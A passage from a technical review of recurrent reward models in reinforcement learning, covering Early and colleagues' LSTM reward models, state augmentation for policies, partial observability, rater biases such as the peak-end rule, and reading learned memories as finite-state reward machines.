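Early and colleagues traced the problem to negative step rewards, which the models predicted and then offset with higher rewards elsewhere. They changed the last layer to use a *Leaky ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, here one millionth. This helped, but some runs still got stuck. They found that the CSC model's stuck runs had a larger share of negative predictions and more variable rewards.

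Some runs likely stayed stuck after the change because the function shrinks both the output and the training signal by a factor of a million wherever the output is negative, so the network learns almost nothing from those steps. Compensation can hardly explain these runs, since an output of −1 now contributes only −0.000001 to the total.

Long episodes also make training harder. The derivative of the squared error with respect to each predicted reward is $2(\hat G - G)$, which is the same for every step. If the predicted return is too low, training pushes all 500 predicted rewards up equally, and only differences between episodes show which steps deserve the increase. To use its memory, the network must learn both to record the steps spent on the pad and to reward hovering differently once there are enough of them. Neither change helps much without the other, which may be why a run can stall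 at about the error of a one-step model.

The memory also has to last. In an LSTM, the fraction of a stored value that remains after several steps is the product of the forget gates at those steps, and the training signal passing back through the memory cell shrinks by the same factor.

| Forget gate at each step | Left after 100 steps | Left after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | practically nothing |
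| 0.99 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 61% |

A forget gate value of 0.99 preserves enough memory for the navigation tasks but loses almost all of it over a full Lunar Lander episode. RUDDER's LSTMs avoid this loss because they have no forget gate.

Early and colleagues propose four remedies for the negative rewards, which they leave to future work:

- An ordinary ReLU would turn every negative reward into zero. If all of a network's outputs start out negative, however, it gets no training signal and never learns, so some runs would need a different starting point or would have to be thrown away.
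- A sigmoid output, which stays between 0 and 1, would rule out negative rewards without cutting off the signal. The designer would need to know the largest possible reward in order to scale it.
- Dividing the rewards by 100 less aggressively, or not at all, would move the typical reward away from zero. They introduced this scaling because large returns made training unstable, and the instability could come back.
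- A penalty on the variance of the predicted rewards would discourage extreme values. Randomized return decomposition already contains a penalty of this kind. It can't be applied to the embedding-space LSTM, which predicts no step rewards during training, and it adds another setting to tune.

The first two depend on knowing that rewards are never negative, so they wouldn't work on Timer.

Early and colleagues left five of each model's ten runs out of their published Lunar Lander errors. Most of the excluded runs never got below an error of 2.1. Some of the runs they kept may have failed too. The instance-space LSTM's average error of 1.223, with a standard error of 0.431, is about what five runs would give if two were stuck near 2.1 and three had reached 0.5.

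Early and colleagues chose runs by their reward error, which requires the true reward for every step. Someone working with human labels doesn't have those rewards, but can compare each run's error on held-out returns with that of a one-step network trained on the same data. If the recurrent model isn't clearly better, either the run has failed or the task doesn't need memory. Retraining from different starting weights helps to tell which. On Lunar Lander, each training run took up to eight hours.

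## How is a policy trained on a reward that depends on the past?

An agent that learns from a reward model with memory needs that memory too, because the best action can depend on what happened earlier. Early and colleagues give the policy the reward model's hidden state as an extra input. This makes the reward Markovian again, so they can train the agent with standard algorithms.

### Why the environment state isn't enough

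Suppose the reward is exactly right but the policy sees only the environment state. In a simplified version of the Timer task, the agent has two possible positions, inside and outside the treasure zone. Each step inside loses 1 point up to step 50 and earns 1 point after that, and the episode ends at step 100. An agent that knows the time waits outside for 50 steps, then goes in and earns 50 points. An agent that sees only its position has to behave the same way at step 10 as at step 60. If it goes in immediately, its gains and losses cancel. Its best option is to go in with a probability of about 1 in 40 at each step and then stay, which earns about 20 points on average.

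*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that the best policy generally depends on history if the reward depends on the whole trajectory, but that some policy using only the current state is optimal if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

Sometimes the agent's position can serve as a memory. In the key-and-treasure task, a route from the start to the key and on to the treasure need not cross itself, so a policy that sees only positions could follow it. Learning that route is harder. Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the immediate reward and the value of the next state:

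$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This update assumes that the next state contains everything that matters for later rewards. Suppose the agent has the key in a quarter of its recorded treasure steps. Q-learning then values each treasure step at about a quarter of a point, whether or not the agent has the key. Because the state doesn't record the pickup, Q-learning gives it no credit and favors the shortest route to the treasure. As the agent takes that route more often, a smaller share of its treasure steps come after a pickup, and the estimated value of the treasure falls towards zero.

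### Putting the memory in the state

*State augmentation* gives the policy the pair $(s_t, h_t)$ in place of $s_t$. To show that this makes the problem Markovian, it is enough to check the transitions and the reward. The pair changes by

$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim D(s_t, a_t),$$

where $D$ is the environment's own transition rule. Both parts depend only on the current pair and the action. The reward is

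$$R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}) = R\big(s_t, a_t, \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)\big),$$

which also depends only on the current pair and the action. Earlier steps therefore add nothing that the pair doesn't already contain. The argument needs the environment's transitions to be Markovian and the hidden state to have no influence on them.

The same argument works for the learned functions $\delta'$ and $R'$, even if they are wrong. It shows that the learned reward is Markovian given the learned memory, not that the reward is good. If the memory is an LSTM, the argument is exact only if the policy receives both the hidden state $h$ and the memory cell $c$, because the LSTM's next update uses both. Early and colleagues describe adding only $h$, although it may carry enough of the information in practice.

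The construction is older than recurrent reward models. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), give the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it. They mention earlier work that added variables to the state for simple requests like this. In their more general method, the designer writes the reward rules in a logic that can refer to the past, and an algorithm labels each state with the relevant history. They prove that a policy has the same value in the expanded problem as the corresponding history-dependent policy has in the original, so an optimal policy for the expanded problem is also optimal for the original.

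Two labels are enough to record whether the agent has ever reached a goal, whereas the number of possible state histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Some rules need many more labels. If the reward depends on whether a condition held exactly $n$ steps ago, the labels have to track the condition over the last $n$ steps, which takes $2^n$ labels. Bacchus and colleagues could build the labels automatically because the designer had written down the rules, but a recurrent reward model has to learn them from returns.

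### The training loop

Each episode of agent training goes through these steps:

1. The environment resets to $s_0$ and the memory resets to its starting value $h'_0$.
2. The policy chooses $a_t$ from $(s_t, h'_t)$.
3. The reward model updates its memory to $h'_{t+1} = \delta'(h'_t, s_t, a_t)$.
4. The reward model computes the reward $R'(s_t, a_t, h'_{t+1})$.
5. The environment moves to $s_{t+1}$.
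6. The learning algorithm stores the old pair, the action, the reward and the new pair $(s_{t+1}, h'_{t+1})$, and updates the policy. The loop returns to step 2.

The reset matters because a key flag left over from the previous episode would give the agent rewards it hadn't earned.

The order of the other steps matters too, and Early and colleagues describe it confusingly. They write that the agent observes $s_t$ joined to the updated hidden state $h'_{t+1}$, but that can't be the input for choosing $a_t$ when the update itself depends on $a_t$. Their footnote on timing gives the order as memory, reward, environment state. The newest values after those updates are $s_{t+1}$ and $h'_{t+1}$, so these should form the input for the next decision. In all five of their tasks, an oracle could update the true memory before the agent acts because that memory depends only on states, but a learned memory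 that takes in actions can't be updated until the action is chosen.

When the policy chooses an action, the memory $h'_t$ is one step behind the state $s_t$. If the agent has just arrived in the key zone, $h'_t$ doesn't yet record the key, but $s_t$ shows that the agent is in the zone, so together they contain everything the policy needs.

Early and colleagues put the reward model in a *wrapper*, a layer of code between the agent and an environment that gives no rewards of its own. The agent's algorithm stays the same but receives two more inputs. Each stored step already contains the memory, so the algorithm can sample past steps in any order without replaying whole episodes. This works because the reward model stays fixed during agent training. Retraining it halfway through would require recomputing the stored memories and rewards from the start of each episode.

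Developers can normally discard a reward model once the agent has learned its policy, but a policy trained with state augmentation needs the memory network for as long as it runs. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) describes a similar problem for multi-objective agents whose state includes the rewards received so far. These agents still need rewards after deployment, which a learned reward model could supply.

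### How well the agents did

Early and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN) for 400 episodes on each of the four navigation tasks, reducing the share of random actions from 100% to 5% over the first 200 episodes. For Lunar Lander, which has continuous engine controls, they used soft actor-critic (SAC) for 800 episodes. They trained one agent for each of the ten runs of each recurrent reward model and scored the agents with the oracle's true reward.

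These agents were compared with two baselines, each with ten runs. Both baselines received the true rewards, and one also received the true hidden state. The other received only the environment state and did poorly, which shows that an accurate reward isn't enough when the policy's input leaves out what the reward depends on.

Among the learned models, the CSC instance-space LSTM produced the best agents. They came closest to the baseline with full access to the ground truth, and beat it on Timer and Lunar Lander. The results are plotted as curves of medians and interquartile ranges, with no table of final scores.

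On Lunar Lander, Early and colleagues also split the score into its parts. Agents trained on any of the three recurrent models learned to land and stay on the pad, and reliably earned the maximum 49 points for it, although those with the embedding-space LSTM took much longer. Only the agents trained with the CSC model reliably learned the second stage of the task. Their points for hovering in the target zone peaked at around 200, while the other agents almost never earned any. The CSC agents still fell well short of the ideal, since an episode has 450 steps left after 50 on the pad.

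Early and colleagues left out some useful comparisons. They didn't train agents on the one-step network's rewards, so they measured the disadvantage of a Markovian reward model only through its prediction errors. They also didn't combine the learned rewards with a recurrent policy or with a policy that sees only the environment state.

### When learned rewards beat the true ones

An agent trained on a copy of the reward shouldn't normally outscore one trained on the original, so Early and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rewards of their best CSC model on Lunar Lander. The oracle gives the same reward throughout the hover zone, but the model gave higher rewards in the upper half, where an agent that acts partly at random is less likely to fall out. The model also gave small negative rewards near the edges of the area, where an episode can end early, and moderate rewards along a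 funnel-shaped region leading up from the pad to the hover zone. These differences may guide an agent towards the hover zone more effectively.

This is plausible, but they examined only one reward model and didn't train an agent on a version without these features. The advantage could also come from the learned memory, which they suggest may be easier for an agent to use than the true one. Pairing the true rewards with the learned memory, and the learned rewards with the true memory, would separate the two explanations.

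The scale of the memory may also explain why the learned models beat the oracle on Timer and Lunar Lander. The true hidden state is a step count up to 100 on Timer and a count up to 50 on Lunar Lander. If the agents received these counts unscaled, one input was far larger than the others, which often makes a neural network harder to train. An LSTM's hidden state always stays between −1 and 1. On Key, Charger and Moving, where the true memory is already a small number, the learned models didn't beat the oracle. This pattern fits the explanation, but five tasks are too few to confirm it.

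The baseline could also have caught up with more training, so the result shows only that the CSC model helped agents learn faster within 800 episodes, not that its reward describes the task better. The funnel could even cause harm in other settings, since an agent might collect moderate rewards in the funnel without ever reaching the zone.

### Giving the policy its own memory

A recurrent policy has its own memory and learns what to store from the rewards it receives. It can remember things that the reward model's memory leaves out, such as the location of a wall it saw earlier. This matters when the state is also missing information that the reward doesn't depend on. However, the policy has to learn to remember the key even though the reward model has already learned to.

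Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, treat writing to memory much like taking an action. At step $t$, the agent draws a new memory state $S_t$ from a distribution $\nu$ that depends on the old memory, the last action $A_{t-1}$ and the new observation $O_t$. It then draws an action $A_t$ from a policy $\phi$ that sees only $S_t$. If $R_{t:H}$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode, the gradient of the expected return is

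$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_{t:H}\big(\nabla \log \nu(S_t \mid S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t) + \nabla \log \phi(A_t \mid S_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first term adjusts the memory and the second adjusts the actions. If episodes in which the memory changes when the agent picks up the key tend to earn more reward afterwards, training makes that change more likely. The reward can depend on the whole history, so in principle a recurrent reward model could supply it.

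Kar and colleagues report that their method did better on five non-Markovian tasks than two methods that learn a memory by predicting future observations. They also prove that the gradient shrinks towards zero, so learning settles, though possibly on a policy that isn't the best. Their bound on the average squared gradient grows roughly as $H^{3.5}$ with episode length $H$, so going from 100 steps to 500 multiplies the bound by about 280. Early and colleagues' arrangement corresponds to fixing the memory in advance and training only the actions.

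Whether a recurrent policy learns to remember also depends on the reward. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) used rewards from the environment to train policies with five kinds of memory, including RetNet, a newer network for sequences, and one policy without memory. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid by trial and error. A wrong step sends it back, but the path stays the same within the episode, so the agent has to remember what it has learned. They trained each policy ten times for 20 million steps and measured how often it succeeded.

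| Reward | LSTM policy | RetNet policy | Policy without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 14% | 16% | 6% |
| With extra reward for progress along the path | 26% | 75% | 5% |
| With extra reward for returning to known tiles | 6% | 7% | 1% |
| With a small cost for each step off the path | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rewards for progress along the path helped because they depend on what the agent needs to remember. Frequent rewards for something irrelevant made matters worse. This suggests that a recurrent policy might train better if the reward model rewards the agent when it takes the key, as RUDDER's redistribution can, instead of only at the treasure. Malegaonkar and colleagues didn't use learned rewards, so this remains untested.

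The last row suggests that even small errors in a reward model can be harmful. The penalty was 1/128 of a point per wrong step, compared with 1 point for success, and it did not change which policy was best. Every agent still learned to stay on tiles it knew were safe. Adding either of two exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for visiting new situations, fixed the problem.

In another task, the agent has to remember an object near the start and use it to choose a direction at a junction. The LSTM policy succeeded 50% of the time, no better than guessing, but reached 98% with one of the bonuses. Its memory was good enough, so the bonus probably changed whether the agent went to look at the object. State augmentation wouldn't solve this problem either, because the agent still has to find the key before the reward model can record it.

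### A reward with memory and a policy without one

Kim and colleagues train a policy that sees only the current state on the Preference Transformer's history-dependent rewards.

In the recorded data, the same state and action can then have different rewards in different episodes. The network that estimates Q-values can't tell these episodes apart, so it learns from the average:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\hat r_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a\big].$$

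The policy in effect trains on a Markovian reward, with the memory averaged out. On a task like Key, it could therefore skip the key, just as a policy trained on a one-step model's rewards could.

Training a policy that sees only the current state does little harm when that state already contains most of what the reward depends on. Averaging the reward over different pasts can even be useful, as when Lin and colleagues trained a one-step network on the GRU's rewards to steady the agent's learning. The average stays fixed with offline data, but when the agent collects its own data, the average and the learning problem change with the agent's behaviour.

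Measuring how much this averaging hurts the policy would require comparing policies with and without the reward model's memory on a task whose true reward depends on history. The true rewards in Kim and colleagues' benchmarks do not.

### Histories the reward model never saw

A reward model learns from episodes that differ from those the agent later produces. In the navigation tasks, the reward model's training episodes consisted of random moves, while a trained agent goes straight to a zone and stays there.

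Early and colleagues found an error of this kind on the Key task. They ran their best CSC model on a hand-written episode in which the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there. The hidden state was correct at first, but then drifted into the region that normally means the agent is in the treasure zone with the key. They suspect the training data caused this, because their selection of episodes guaranteed plenty of visits to the treasure with the key but did not guarantee any without it. A long stay in the treasure zone therefore almost always went together with having the key. They suggest adding another group of episodes to the data to break this link.

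With state augmentation, drift causes the reward model to start rewarding treasure steps that are worth nothing, and it also gives the policy a memory that wrongly indicates the agent has the key. The agent may also learn to exploit the error by waiting in the treasure zone until the memory changes.

Skipping the key earns more predicted reward only if the memory drifts quickly. Suppose the direct route to the treasure takes 5 steps, the route through the key zone takes 12, and the episode lasts 100. Fetching the key first earns 88 predicted points. Going straight to the treasure earns $95 - d$, where $d$ is the number of steps between reaching the treasure and the drift. The shortcut is better only if $d$ is less than 7. This may be why agents could do well on Key despite the fault, but with a longer detour to the key, the shortcut would be better even if the memory drifted more slowly.

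A project with human labels has no oracle to check against, and the agent's predicted return would look excellent despite the problem. To detect it, people would have to watch and label some of the trained agent's episodes. If the project alternates between training the reward model and the agent, as Early and colleagues suggest, those labels could also be used in the next round of reward-model training.

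Another option is to show the policy how uncertain the memory is. *RM-VLM* (2026) tracks progress through a task with a reward machine, a finite-state machine whose current state determines which reward function applies. The policy receives the environment state and a probability for each machine state. A vision-language model labels what is happening in each environment state, but querying it at every step is too slow while the agent is acting, so the method trains a small classifier to imitate its labels. That classifier can also make mistakes in situations missing from its training data, but the policy can respond differently to a 55% chance of holding the key than to a 99% chance.

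## Is the missing information in the environment or in the evaluator's judgement?

The missing information can be in the environment or in the evaluator's judgement, and return labels alone often can't show which. A one-step reward model fails whenever the same steps earn different returns in different episodes. This can happen because the objective depends on the order of visible events, because the environment hides something from the agent, or because the evaluator reacts to something the agent never sees. Adding memory to the reward model fully solves only the problem of order, because the memory can hold only what is in the agent's history.

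### Three explanations for the same labels

Suppose an agent spends 10 steps in the treasure zone in every episode, and its return is 10 in half the episodes and 0 in the rest.

| Explanation | Example | Does the hidden variable change what happens next? | Does the agent's history settle its value? | What a recurrent reward model can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-dependent objective | The treasure pays only after a visit to the key zone | No | Yes | The exact memory |
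| Hidden environment variable | The key zone holds a key only half the time, and the key also opens a door | Yes | Partly | A belief, meaning a probability for each hidden value |
| Unseen influence on the rater | The rater is generous on some days and strict on others | No | No | An average over the rater's moods |

With the unreliable key zone, a visit raises the chance that the agent has the key from 0 to 50%. If the agent then tries the door, the result shows whether it has the key, and a recurrent model can learn to use that evidence. The agent's observations contain no information about the rater's mood, so the model's best prediction is a return of 5 every time.

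### Objectives that no one-step reward can express

Some objectives depend on more than the current step even when the agent sees everything. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that for each definition there are tasks that no Markovian reward captures. One such task is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is, when the state contains only the agent's position.

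A smaller task shows why. Take two states, X and Y, that alternate whatever the agent does, and two actions, 1 and 2. The agent should use a different action in each state. With a Markovian reward, a policy's value is a contribution from X plus a contribution from Y. Write $x_1, x_2$ for the contributions of the two actions in X and $y_1, y_2$ for those in Y. If both acceptable policies have the best possible value $M$, then

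$$x_1 + y_2 = M, \qquad x_2 + y_1 = M, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (x_1 + y_1) + (x_2 + y_2) = 2M.$$

The two policies that repeat one action therefore also average $M$ between them. Neither can exceed $M$, so both score exactly $M$, and the reward doesn't distinguish correct behavior from incorrect. A reward with memory solves the problem by giving 1 point whenever the action differs from the previous one.

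Even with memory, a reward function can't express every preference in Abel and colleagues' examples. In another example, one policy should rank above a second policy that differs only in the action it takes in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical episodes, so no reward function can rank one above the other, with or without memory.

Their returns are also discounted, so the timing of a reward matters even without memory. A one-step reward function could rank path A above path B by rewarding the key, which comes earlier on path A. But an agent trained on that function would have no reason to go on to the treasure.

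Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable Markovian reward or reports that none exists. It needs a finite environment with known transitions and a complete description of the task, which a set of human labels doesn't provide. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable Markovian reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike.

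*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond counterexamples and derives exact conditions for multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

### The spectator condition

Early and colleagues limit their method to hidden states that "spectate", meaning that events in the environment change them but they never change the environment. A key that opens a door would not qualify.

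State augmentation relies on the hidden state affecting only the reward. If the hidden state also determines whether a door opens, for example, the reward model's memory may contain everything needed to predict the reward but not everything the agent needs to predict where an action leads.

Early and colleagues say the hidden state can be placed either in the rater's mind or in a part of the environment that only the rater can see. They treat the choice as a preference because the model is fitted the same way in both cases. But the choice matters when the model is used. If a second rater takes over, an agent that has picked up a key still has it, but the first rater's mood no longer counts.

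### Enough memory to predict the reward but not to act

*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) uses a task that violates the spectator condition. Three rooms open onto a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room. Eating the cookie earns 1 point, and the agent can then press the button again.

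Eating the cookie is visible, so a one-step reward model can fit every return exactly. The agent still needs to remember whether it has pressed the button and which room it has checked. Just after a press, each room has a 50% chance of holding the cookie. If the blue room is empty, the cookie must be in the green one.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three reward machines that all give the correct reward. The naive one stores nothing useful. A machine with three states is enough for optimal behaviour, which is to press the button, check the blue room, then check the green room. A machine with four states records whether there is no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room or a cookie in the blue room. It predicts what the agent will see next as well as the full history does.

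Because fitting the reward can lead to the naive machine, they choose the machine that best predicts the next observation. Choosing the machine that leads to the best behaviour would require solving the task again for every candidate. On three partially observable tasks, agents that used the learned machine as memory did significantly better than standard algorithms with recurrent policies.

Malegaonkar and colleagues call this problem *structural sparsity*. A task has it if a finite-state machine can reproduce the expected return without the history that the task requires. A recurrent reward model trained on cookie returns would have the same problem, because nothing in its training loss encourages the LSTM to store the button press. Giving the LSTM's hidden state to the policy wouldn't help the agent find the cookie. The policy would need its own memory, or the reward model would also have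 to be trained to predict observations. The five control tasks of Early and colleagues don't expose the problem because their hidden variables affect only the reward.

### Learning a reward from beliefs

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study what happens when the reward depends on a hidden environment state. The learner sees noisy observations, actions and comparisons between trajectories, but never the hidden state or the reward. It also has an approximate model of the environment, learned from recordings. The model's estimate $P$ gives the chance of each next state, and its estimate $\Phi$ gives the chance of each observation. The learner uses them to update its belief $b_t$ at every step:

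$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; \Phi(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

The sum predicts the next hidden state from the current belief, and $\Phi$ then gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation $o_{t+1}$. The reward for a step is the average reward over the belief, $\sum_s b_t(s)\,r(s, a_t)$. The learner adds up these rewards over each trajectory and fits $r$ with the Bradley–Terry formula.

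Their main theorem bounds the error in the learned reward by a statistical part and a part due to belief error. With $N$ comparisons and $d$ reward features, the statistical part is proportional to $\sqrt{d/N}$. The other part grows with the square root of the average belief error and doesn't shrink with more comparisons.

The theorem gives only a loose upper bound on the error. With the settings of the paper's experiment and its smallest belief error, the part of the bound that doesn't shrink is about 8. The method's estimates can't be wrong by more than about 4.4 on the same scale, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible error in that case.

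In the experiment, Zolnouri and Cayci simulated between 10 and 50,000 comparisons of 10-step trajectories. They distorted the features to match a chosen belief error, rather than learning an environment model or computing beliefs from observations. The error in the learned reward fell as comparisons were added, and for a given number of comparisons it was generally larger when the beliefs were worse. Part of that second effect comes from the error measure, which puts more weight on mistakes when the belief error is larger. With an ordinary distance measure, larger belief errors did not always give larger reward errors.

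Errors in the environment model also enter the belief at every step. To show that they don't build up, Zolnouri and Cayci assume that

$$(1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1,$$

where $\kappa_P$ and $\kappa_\Phi$ lie between 0 and 1. The value of $\kappa_P$ measures how much the possible next states overlap for the two hidden states that overlap least, and $\kappa_\Phi$ does the same for observations. A key that the agent keeps for good fails this test. "Has key" and "no key" never lead to the same next state, so $\kappa_P = 0$ and the left side is at least 1. The guarantee therefore suits environments that forget quickly, while the reward models in earlier sections need memory because something lasts. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

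They also assume that the rater judges by the ideal belief, and so knows no more about the hidden state than the observations reveal. This assumption fails if the rater can see the key in the robot's hand but the observations don't reveal it.

### When the history doesn't reveal the rater's state

Kausik and colleagues allow the rater's internal state to be random. For instance, a reader's reaction to a text might depend on the words so far, earlier reactions and chance. The internal state still does not affect the environment, but the agent's history no longer determines its value.

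One can prove that, for any policy, replacing the internal state with its probability distribution given the visible history leaves the expected total reward unchanged. If the goal is to maximise expected reward, the agent therefore loses nothing by learning only the average reward given that history.

This result is about rewards, and averaging labels can give a different answer. Suppose a rater values behaviour P at 4 points in a good mood and 0 in a bad mood, but always values behaviour Q at 1.5. If both moods are equally likely, P is better, with an average of 2. With the yes/no formula, P gets a thumbs up 98% of the time in a good mood and 50% in a bad one, or 74% overall, while Q gets one 82% of the time. A reward model trained on the pooled verdicts would therefore rank Q above P. Numerical return labels avoid this problem, because a model that minimises squared error learns the average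 return.

Averaging also assumes that the rater's mood is unrelated to the behaviour being rated. If a strict rater happens to judge most of the episodes with a new gait, the model will learn too low a reward for that gait.

### Where history dependence in human judgement comes from

Early and colleagues describe three sources, with an example of each.

- **Ambiguous subtasks.** A judge scores a gymnastics routine made up of several manoeuvres. It is hard to define in advance where each one starts and ends, but the judge knows it when they see it. The hidden state is the current manoeuvre and how complete it is.
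- **Mood.** A personal assistant robot learns from its owner's occasional satisfaction ratings. The owner's mood affects which driving style or evening meal they prefer.
- **Cognitive biases.** A holiday-planning agent learns from star ratings. People tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its ending, a pattern that psychologists call the *peak-end rule*.

The gymnastics example fits the spectator condition well, but the robot example fits only under narrow assumptions. The owner's mood must follow from events the robot observed, which fails if the owner had a bad day at work. The mood must also affect nothing except the ratings, which fails if an irritable owner cancels dinner. Mood can also carry over from one rating to the next, but the reward model resets its memory at the start of every episode.

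The peak-end rule is easier to represent. In a simplified version, the star rating is the average of the best day and the last day.

| Holiday | Enjoyment on days 1 to 5 | Total enjoyment | Star rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 6 |
| Uneven | 3, 3, 9, 3, 7 | 25 | 8 |

A recurrent model can reproduce these ratings by storing the best day so far and the rating the holiday would have received if it had ended the day before. If the reward for each day is the change in the rating, the rewards for the uneven holiday are 3, 0, 6, −3 and 2, which add up to 8. Day 4 has a negative reward because it would have made a poor ending.

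Early and colleagues tested none of the three sources with people.

### Should an agent maximise a biased reward?

An agent that maximises the star rating would spend the budget on one spectacular day and a good finish, while one that maximises total enjoyment would spread it evenly. Early and colleagues raise the question of which objective is right in a footnote, but leave it to others with more relevant expertise. They connect it to the differences between what people want and what they would like to want, and between experienced and remembered enjoyment. Their holiday example leans towards using the evaluator's bias, since they suggest that the agent could prioritise key moments when planning the schedule and budget.

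They argue that the reward model should include the bias in either case. A model without it could only fit the uneven holiday's 8-star rating by overvaluing some of its days.

However, including the bias doesn't make it possible to remove it afterwards. One traveller might care about every day equally but remember mainly the best one and the last one. Another might truly want a single memorable day and a good ending. The two would agree on the rating of every holiday, including 8 stars for the uneven one, so star ratings alone could not tell them apart. To separate the bias from the preference, a designer needs other evidence, such as ratings collected during the holiday.

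The case for removing the bias is strongest when the rater judges something other than their own experience. If a safety reviewer gives too much weight to the last seconds of a driving clip, that is a measurement error, and training on it would teach the car to finish each clip smoothly. The case is weaker when holidaymakers rate their own trips, because the memories are part of what they paid for.

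In effect, Kim and colleagues leave the bias out when they train agents on the Preference Transformer's unweighted rewards.

### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

| Test | Order-dependent objective | Hidden environment variable | Unseen influence on the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the suspected variable to the state and refit a one-step model | Error falls | Error falls if someone can measure the variable | Error falls only if someone recorded the influence |
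| Relabel the same steps in a different order | Labels change | Often impossible, because the order changes what happens | No consistent change |
| Relabel the same clip on another day | Labels stay the same | Labels stay the same | Labels change |
| Predict the next observation with and without the history | History doesn't help | History helps | History doesn't help |

The first test shows that a variable matters, but it works only for variables the designer has thought of. The last test needs no labels, and it is the only one that would reveal the hidden variable in the cookie task, where a one-step model already fits the returns.

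Two toy problems from Early and colleagues seem to be the closest anyone has come to the first test. The one-step model works on Toggle Switch, where the instances include the switch's position, and fails on Push Switch, where they don't. But Early and colleagues built both problems, so they already knew which variable was missing. Toro Icarte and colleagues use prediction of the next observation to choose a memory, not to diagnose a reward model.

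No published study appears to have asked people to relabel reordered clips. The test would be inexpensive, but cutting a recording into pieces and swapping them would make the robot appear to jump from place to place. It would be better to record two complete runs that contain the same events in opposite orders, like paths A and B. If order doesn't matter to raters, their choices between the two runs should split about evenly. With 100 independent choices, a split as uneven as 65 to 35 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

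A clear preference for one order could still reflect either a real objective or a bias. It would help distinguish the two to include some pairs where the order shouldn't matter, such as a robot washing a cup and wiping a table in either order. If raters consistently prefer the run that ends with the more impressive chore, the likely cause is the peak-end rule.

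## Can the learned memory be read, or turned into a finite-state machine?

A memory of two numbers can be read by plotting it. Early and colleagues did this, and their best models had stored roughly what the rewards depended on. A finite-state machine would be easier to check than a plot, because it is a list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. Established methods extract such machines from recurrent networks that accept or reject sequences and from networks that choose actions, but no published work appears to have extracted one from a recurrent reward model trained on episode or segment labels.

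### Plots of the hidden state

If the hidden state has two numbers, each step of an episode gives one point on a plane. Early and colleagues coloured these points by the true situation, such as whether the agent had the key.

The clearest plots came from the CSC model, whose head network also receives the features of the current step. On Key, steps with the key and steps without it formed separate groups. The groups also split by the agent's horizontal position, which reflects its two possible starting zones and does not affect the reward. On Timer, the points lay along a curve in time order and were sparser around step 50, where the treasure's reward changes sign. Each step adds one point, so the memory changes more per step in the sparse stretch, which makes it easier to tell "before" from "after". On Lunar Lander, a similar gap separated steps before the lander had spent 50 steps on the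 pad from later ones. The other two LSTMs separated these cases less sharply.

These plots show the method at its best. Early and colleagues knew in advance that two numbers were enough, but the designer of a real task wouldn't. They also used the oracle to colour the points and to choose which run to plot, the one with the lowest reward error for each model and task. With human labels, the same plot would show groups of points without identifying what each group represents.

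The plots also leave out the LSTM's memory cell, so two steps at the same point on the plane may still have different memories.

### Probe trajectories

Early and colleagues also wrote short episodes by hand and tracked the hidden state through them. Interpreting these *probe trajectories* requires no oracle, because the person who wrote the episode knows what happened in it.

| Task | What the agent does in the probe | What the CSC model's hidden state does |
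|---|---|---|
| Key | Collects the key, then waits in the treasure zone | Changes region at the pickup and again on entering the treasure zone |
| Key | Crosses the treasure zone before collecting the key | Enters a separate region for "in the treasure zone without the key" |
| Charger | Moves in and out of the charging zone | Follows these moves, and the charge can be worked out from it |
| Timer | Jumps in and out of the treasure zone | Follows the jumps, but less clearly near step 50 |
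| Lunar Lander | Lands, then slips off the pad too early | Stays on the side for fewer than 50 steps on the pad |

The Key probes show that the memory recorded both whether the agent had the key and whether it was in the treasure zone. The head network could already get the zone from the agent's current position, so this part of the memory is redundant.

Another probe on the Key task exposed the fault in which the memory drifts to "has key" while the agent waits in the treasure zone without the key. Early and colleagues found this because they thought to write that episode. Extracting a finite-state machine is a more systematic way to look for such faults.

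### A machine for the key task

A reward machine reads one event at each step, outputs a reward and moves to its next state. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it as a Mealy machine, a standard type of finite-state machine whose output depends on the current state and the input, with real numbers as outputs. The key task needs two states:

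| Current state | Event: key zone | Event: treasure zone | Event: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Reward 0, go to "key" | Reward 0, stay | Reward 0, stay |
| Key | Reward 0, stay | Reward 1, stay | Reward 0, stay |

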